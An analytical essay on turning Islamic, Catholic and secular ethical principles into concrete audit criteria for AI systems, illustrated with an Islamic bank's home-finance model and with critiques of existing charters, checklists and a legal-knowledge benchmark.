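Kosher certification, which tells shoppers that food complies with Jewish dietary law, shows how private inspectors can become trustworthy even though companies pay them. In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton describes how common fraud was in the American kosher meat trade in the early twentieth century, when supervisors often depended on the businesses they supervised. Large certification agencies, such as the Orthodox Union, later became intermediaries between companies and inspectors. Agencies compete on their reputation for reliability. Each also has a reason to check its rivals' work, because the factories it certifies often use ingredients certified by other agencies. A small group of strictly observant shoppers reads labels closely and reports mistakes. Many people in the kosher trade also regard their work as a religious duty.

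Islamic finance shares religious food certification's sense of religious duty, and Islamic banks can lose customers if they become known for breaking the rules. But a bank's scholars usually work for that bank rather than for a certifier with its own brand to protect, and one bank's home loans seldom depend on another bank's audit. Mistakes are also much harder for customers to spot than a forbidden ingredient on a food label. A home buyer, for example, is unlikely to know which day the bank bought the house.

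## Proposals for religious and values-based criteria in AI audits

An Islamic bank can use an AI model to decide who gets home finance, at what mark-up and under which contract. Shariah auditors check the bank's contracts against its scholars' rulings. Since 2024 Muslim institutions and researchers have proposed religious standards for the AI as well, and in 2026 the Pope joined the debate. Most of these proposals consist of principles such as justice or benefit. An audit criterion has to be specific enough that two auditors with the same evidence would agree on whether the bank had met it.

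### Islamic principles for AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out of a meeting in Doha in May 2025. The academy is the body of jurists attached to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mainly Muslim states. It ruled that people may develop and use AI on six conditions:

1. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
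2. It brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People use it honestly, with proper documentation and transparency.

The condition on funding goes beyond anything in an ordinary AI audit. If "lawful" means lawful under Islamic law, a developer that had borrowed at interest might fail it, however well its model behaved. Once scholars had defined what counts as an insult, an auditor could test the condition on insults by putting provocative questions to a chatbot. But most AI systems benefit some people and harm others, and the resolution gives no method for weighing the two. It sets no thresholds and assigns nobody to check compliance. It recommends only more symposiums and a study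 of whether AI should have legal personality.

The academy had reviewed an earlier document, the Riyadh Charter. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) launched it with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) in September 2024, and 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). The two texts are not independent, because ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, presented the Charter at the academy's session on AI and chaired the committee that drafted the session's decisions, according to ICESCO (2025).

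ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a briefing for education ministers, justifies a separate text by arguing that existing charters claim to be universal but overlook local cultures, are too general and abstract, and treat public and commercial uses of AI alike. The Charter sorts its principles by whether they apply to AI systems, people or institutions. Designers should respect human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity. Developers and users should be wise, responsible, competent and reliable. Institutions should keep humans in control and compensate people whom AI harms. The Charter adds a principle of "truth and authenticity", meant to demand more than transparency.

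ICESCO's complaint about abstract principles applies to much of its own list. An auditor could check whether a bank has a procedure for compensating customers, but would struggle to judge whether its programmers are wise. In December 2025, ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to put the Charter into practice (ICESCO, 2025). Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index* reports that an index based on the Charter will use measurable indicators. However, the index will rate countries' readiness for AI, so a country could score well even if one of its banks ran an unfair model.

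### A checklist for Islamic lenders

Two researchers at the University of Malaya came closer to real audit criteria. Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli (2025), in *Bias Algoritma AI dalam Penilaian Kredit di Institusi Kewangan Islam*, compared research on credit-scoring models with the Qur'an and its classical commentaries, and drew up an eight-point checklist for banks:

- The bank's Shariah committee approves the system's purpose before launch.
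- The bank audits the system for bias.
- It encrypts customers' data and keeps logs of access to sensitive data for at least seven years.
- A filter detects interest, excessive uncertainty (gharar) and gambling.
- The system explains its decisions to customers.
- Fraud detection has an error rate below 0.3 per cent.
- Part of the bank's lending goes to poorer households and very small businesses, and the bank reports its social effects every year.
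- Shariah and technology experts monitor the system in use, and the authorities receive an annual audit.

An auditor could use several of these points with little change. A good secular audit would also cover encryption, access logs and explanations. The religious additions are the committee's approval, the filter for forbidden transactions and, to some extent, the duty to lend to poorer people.

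The committee's approval rests on the principle of sincere intention. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, a related Malaysian paper by Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, concludes that AI has no legal capacity in Islamic law, so people or institutions stay responsible for what it does. This makes sincere intention easier to audit, because the auditor can look for it in what people did rather than inside the model. The auditor can check that the bank wrote down a purpose, that the committee approved it, and that the developers trained the model to serve it.

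The bias requirement still needs work because Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli want fairness above 95 per cent in "accuracy between groups", which has at least three possible meanings. For example, a model could be right about 88 per cent of men and 85 per cent of women, and approve 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women.

| Possible meaning of the 95 per cent rule | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right at least 95% of the time in each group | 88% and 85% | Fail |
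| Accuracy in one group is at least 95% of accuracy in the other | 85 ÷ 88 = 97% | Pass |
| The approval rate of one group is at least 95% of the other's | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% | Fail |

A bank that could choose the meaning after seeing the results would choose the middle one. The paper also repeats a claim that language software finds clauses with gharar with 28 per cent accuracy and an 11 per cent error rate. Accuracy and error normally add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of those figures must measure something else. Nobody should build the software into an audit before establishing what the figures mean. Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli propose the checklist but did not apply it to any bank's model. They suggest an index for auditing bias as future work.

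### The FAITH framework for halal certification

Halal certifiers, which approve food and other products as permissible for Muslims, have started to use AI to screen ingredients. Arpan's *Halal Intelligence 5.0* proposes five principles for them: fairness, accountability, integrity, transparency and halal-compliance (FAITH). The proposal draws on 127 earlier studies, 35 interviews with scholars, certifiers and AI specialists, and case studies of 12 certification bodies. Arpan gives the number of countries as eight but names nine, and does not report how many interviewees held each view.

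The study describes some practical problems well. A tool trained mostly on products from South-East Asia or the Middle East may misjudge foods common among African or Western Muslims. If it was trained on the rules of one school of Islamic law, it may reject products that another school accepts. Nobody has settled whether the developer, the software seller or the certifier is responsible when the tool wrongly approves a product.

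FAITH specifies which subjects an auditor should examine, but not what result would count as a pass. It leaves standards, audits and certification to a later stage. Arpan's best example of good practice is Singapore, where software helps screen ingredients but qualified halal officers make the final decision. Requiring an officer's decision could become a clear criterion, because an auditor can check a year's approvals for any that no officer signed.

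### Catholic and secular proposals

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, about AI, in May 2026. In paragraph 71 he asks for "independent checks", and in a later passage he warns that "a more moral AI is not enough". An audit could be one such check, but neither phrase specifies anything for an auditor to measure. The warning is useful for anyone designing religious criteria, because even if no priest or imam would object to a model's answers, an audit of those answers would not cover who controls the model or whom it puts out of work.

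At the launch in the Vatican, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said developers faced incentives such as competition and financial pressure, and asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Unlike a critic, an auditor needs an agreed standard to do useful work.

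Secular versions of the idea are older. The philosophers Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi developed ethics-based auditing, in which an auditor compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles, often ones the organisation has adopted itself. They followed such an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca for a year. The difficulties included deciding which systems the audit should cover and measuring whether it had improved anything, and Islamic banks would face both of these problems.

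IEEE 7000, a standard that an international engineers' association published in 2021, describes how to bring values into the design of a system. Developers ask the people the system will affect what matters to them, rank the answers, turn them into requirements and record how the design meets each one. Customers of an Islamic bank could name the ban on interest, and it would become a requirement like any other. The standard does not specify which values should take priority. An auditor can check that the developers followed the process, but the same process could lead an Islamic bank to build a product that excludes interest and a conventional lender to build one that charges it.

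### Five criteria for one home-finance model

Suppose an Islamic bank uses a model to approve applicants and set their mark-up, and a chatbot to recommend products. The table lists five criteria that someone might propose for this bank, and what would settle whether the bank meets each one.

| Proposed criterion | Evidence | What somebody must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Never recommends an interest-bearing product | The list of products the software can choose from, and test conversations | Which contracts count as interest |
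| Never adds to the bank's profit when a customer pays late | Test accounts with missed payments | Whether the bank may recover its actual costs |
| Gives true reasons for refusals | Refused applications, resubmitted with the stated problem corrected | How complete a reason has to be |
| Helps people on low incomes | The share of finance they receive, and how many later lose their homes | The income limit, the share and the acceptable number of failures |
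| Serves justice | Approval and error rates for each group | Which measure of fairness to use |

The criterion on interest is the easiest to test if the software can choose only from a fixed list. The auditor compares the list with the scholars' rulings and confirms that nothing else can get through. A chatbot that writes its own sentences is harder, because "never" covers conversations that nobody has had yet. If the auditor runs *n* varied test conversations and finds no bad recommendation, the true failure rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about:

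3/*n*

If 3,000 test conversations produce no forbidden recommendations, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. A bank whose chatbot has 200,000 similar conversations a year could still give up to 200 customers a forbidden recommendation. The auditor can support a claim of "fewer than one in 1,000" but not "never", and real customers may ask things the testers did not think of.

Late payment is simpler to test. In a murabaha, the bank sells a house at a disclosed mark-up, and the price is fixed on the day of the sale. The auditor creates a test account that owes 6,250 dirhams a month, skips two payments and checks the balance. If the software adds more than the scholars allow, it fails the test.

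An auditor can test the criterion on reasons by resubmitting an application. Suppose a letter tells an applicant that a monthly income of 9,000 dirhams is below the minimum of 10,000. The auditor resubmits the application with an income of 10,500 and changes nothing else. If the model still rejects it, the reason in the letter was false or incomplete. Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli recommend SHAP or LIME, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. These estimates can mislead in individual cases, so resubmission is a useful check on them.

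A bank could meet a lending target for poorer customers by giving them finance they cannot afford, so the auditor would need several years of repayment records as well as the number of approvals.

An auditor cannot test whether a model "serves justice" until somebody chooses a fairness measure, because the common measures conflict. The Qur'an does not directly specify one. One verse that Abdul Aziz and Zulkepli cite, 4:58, requires people to hand over what they hold in trust to those entitled to it and to judge fairly. A scholar might infer that a reliable payer is entitled to a fair decision, and compare how often the model wrongly refuses reliable payers in each group. Another might start from the duty of care for the poor and compare the groups' approval rates. Both readings are reasonable, but they could lead to opposite audit results for the same model.

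An Islamic bank has an advantage here over most organisations that use AI, because it already employs a committee to settle such questions and its auditors already accept the committee's rulings. If the committee chose a measure and a limit, the auditor would only have to do the same arithmetic as in a secular bias audit. The committee would need statistical advice to understand the choice, and should decide before anyone has seen the model's results.

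### What a test of religious knowledge can establish

A bank might also want to know whether its chatbot understands Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 718 questions based on 38 legal texts from seven schools, spanning about 1,200 years. A specialist in Islamic law read the texts and extracted 271 questions with answers, which the team developed into 13 kinds of task. The tasks include naming a book's author, giving the conditions of a valid contract and explaining the reason behind a ruling. Most questions name the text or school concerned, so they have a definite answer even when the schools disagree.

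The researchers tested nine models, all but one released in 2025. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal. Two experts in Islamic law separately marked 140 answers to the harder questions. Their agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so even specialists with the answer in front of them sometimes disagreed on the mark.

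GPT-5 did best, with 67.65 per cent of its answers correct, but 21.25 per cent contained made-up information or serious errors. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 30.96 per cent correct. Models were often better at explaining the reason for a ruling than at listing the exact conditions of a contract. They also rarely declined to answer for lack of knowledge, and even the leading models refused fewer than 4 per cent of questions.

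The overall scores depend heavily on how the tasks are weighted. Each is the plain average of the 13 task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267.

| | Average of the 13 tasks | Share of all 718 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65% | 553 correct, 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96% | 368 correct, 51% |

The weaker model gains most because it scored 98 per cent on the largest task, which asks whether a book covers a given subject. It scored 9 per cent on listing the conditions of contracts. A bank that set a pass mark of 50 per cent would pass or fail this model depending on which average it used, and neither average would show that the model could hardly ever list a contract's conditions.

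The researchers also asked 51 questions that each contained a false assumption. In one, the assumption was that the jurist Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for later delivery. The correct number is six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 8 per cent of the false assumptions after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86 per cent. Customers often misremember religious rules, so this part of the test is probably the most relevant to a bank's chatbot.

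Companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the models a bank would buy today perform. The tested models also answered from memory, whereas a bank's chatbot could look up the committee's rulings and might then do much better.

Even a high score would leave most of the home-finance audit undone. A chatbot can answer every question about the law of sale correctly while the bank using it sells houses before it owns them. The model that approves applicants doesn't answer religious questions, so the score wouldn't cover it. A high score also wouldn't give a machine religious authority. Elmahjub and colleagues note that Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots to issue religious rulings, and that the Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to check what AI produces on religious matters.

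Among the Islamic proposals, IslamicLegalBench comes closest to offering published results, but it tests knowledge rather than a system in use at a bank or hospital. Arpan mentions regular audits of Singapore's halal software but gives no findings. None of these works reports an audit of a working AI system against religious criteria, so the arguments for and against such audits rest on experience with other kinds of audit.

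### The case for religious criteria

Supporters can point out that AI audits already contain value choices, such as New York City's decision to require hiring ratios by sex and race but not by age or disability. This is a good reason for auditors to be open about values, but it isn't by itself a reason to choose religious ones, since a secular committee could make the same choices.

The need for assurance is a stronger argument. A bias audit of the home-finance model would compare approvals for men and women but would not check for interest, which many customers chose the bank to avoid. They cannot check the software themselves. If the bank advertises its AI as compliant with Islamic law, an independent check protects customers from a false claim, and people who don't share their faith can support that. The same applies to a school that promises parents an AI tutor in keeping with its religious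 teaching, or to a Catholic hospital that says its software follows church guidance.

Religious institutions also have relevant expertise. Shariah auditors test samples of transactions against written rulings, and kosher agencies have spent decades inspecting companies that pay them. They understand rules that a software tester would miss. But auditors who understand both Islamic law and accounting are already scarce, and a specialist in the law of sale may know little about machine learning, so the first audits of this kind would need teams of religious and technical experts.

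### Objections and replies

Religions disagree with one another, and their members disagree among themselves. Malaysia's central scholars allow a sale and buy-back that most Gulf scholars reject, so a model built for a bank in Kuala Lumpur could fail an audit in Bahrain. Auditors can address this by naming the school, committee and rulings they applied, much as IslamicLegalBench cites the text behind each question, so that customers can decide whether they accept those rulings. This works for a bank with its own customers, but it cannot produce one religious standard for a whole country's hospitals. Catholic hospitals in the United States follow directives that forbid sterilisation as birth control. A medical chatbot that followed those directives by leaving out the option would keep it from patients of another faith, or none, who could not get care elsewhere.

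It is also unclear who may speak for a religion. Fifty-three governments have approved the Riyadh Charter, but that does not mean their Muslim citizens have. A company could also look for a lenient scholar, just as it can look for a lenient auditor. Supporters can answer that believers already choose between authorities, as shoppers do between kosher agencies, and that the UAE's central scholars stop banks from shopping around for rulings. These answers conflict because no country can fully have both competing authorities, which give believers a choice, and a central authority, which gives auditors one standard.

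Religious bodies can make vague principles auditable by choosing something to count, as the criteria on interest and late payment show. Secular auditors did the same with "treat applicants fairly", which is no more precise than the criteria, such as benefit and justice, that critics will call too vague. Some principles will probably never become criteria, and a bank should keep those as goals and leave them off the certificate.

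Religious criteria can conflict with equality law. In *Markham v. Colonial Mortgage Service* (1979), a US appeals court held that a lender broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, when it refused to combine the incomes of an engaged couple because they were not yet married. The lender's reasons were commercial, but a criterion against helping unmarried couples buy a home together would require the same refusal. Supporters can reply that most Islamic finance rules restrict contracts rather than customers. A ban on interest applies to everyone, and an Islamic bank can sell a house to a Christian or an unmarried couple on the same terms as to anyone else. Where a criterion does restrict customers, the law should take priority. The UAE already tells Shariah auditors to put the country's commercial law ahead of a bank's own scholars.

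State neutrality is a problem when a government writes or enforces religious criteria. New York State once defined kosher food by Orthodox Jewish rules. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck the law down because it entangled the state with religion and favoured one branch of Judaism. The state replaced it with a law that requires sellers of kosher food to disclose who certified it but does not define "kosher", and the same court upheld that version in 2012. A US regulator could probably require a bank to say which scholars approved its AI, but not decide whether the scholars were right. Countries whose law already includes Islamic rules for banks have more freedom to set such criteria.

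Perhaps the most serious practical danger is that a religious seal hides weak technical testing. Suppose the home-finance model recommends no forbidden products but approves women at 60 per cent of the rate for men with the same income and record. A certificate that covers only the products would be accurate, but many customers would take it as approval of the whole system. Believers may be more trusting than other customers, which would make this kind of audit-washing more effective. The best response is to require that a system pass a technical audit before it can get the religious certificate, and that the certificate list what nobody tested. A religious body has good reason to insist on this because it has its own reputation to protect.

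### Four ways to add the criteria

| Design | What happens at a bank | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on everyone | Every lender's model must meet the religious criteria | No lender can opt out | Imposes one faith's rules on people who do not share it |
| Optional module | A lender that wants it adds religious tests to an ordinary AI audit | The religious result comes with a technical one | Few auditors can do both parts |
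| Separate certificate | A religious body runs its own audit and issues its own seal | Specialists keep control, and the state can stay out | The seal may cover a model that works badly |
| Disclosure | The lender publishes the values it applied and who chose them | Works for secular values as well | A lender can be open about a poor standard |

Making religious criteria binding on every AI system would be hard to defend in any country with more than one faith, and the objections about authority and neutrality apply fully to such criteria. If a value has wide enough support to bind everyone, legislators can write it into general law in secular terms, as they have with protection from discrimination.

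For a bank, the optional module looks better than the separate certificate. AAOIFI, the Islamic finance standard-setter, waived its separate Shariah audit in some cases to avoid duplicate work. A separate religious audit of a bank's AI would also duplicate work, because both audit teams would need access to the model, the customer records and the bank's staff. A separate certificate makes more sense for halal or kosher food, where certifiers already have their own inspectors and brands. A country that already regulates Islamic banks could make the module compulsory only for lenders that call themselves Islamic.

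Disclosure takes little enough work to require in every AI audit, religious or not. Judging by New York's hiring audits, few people will read the results, so disclosure would mainly help researchers, regulators and competing certifiers. For the home-finance model, a page would be enough to name the scholars and the rulings they applied, give the fairness measure and the reason for choosing it, and report how many test conversations the auditor ran and how many went wrong.
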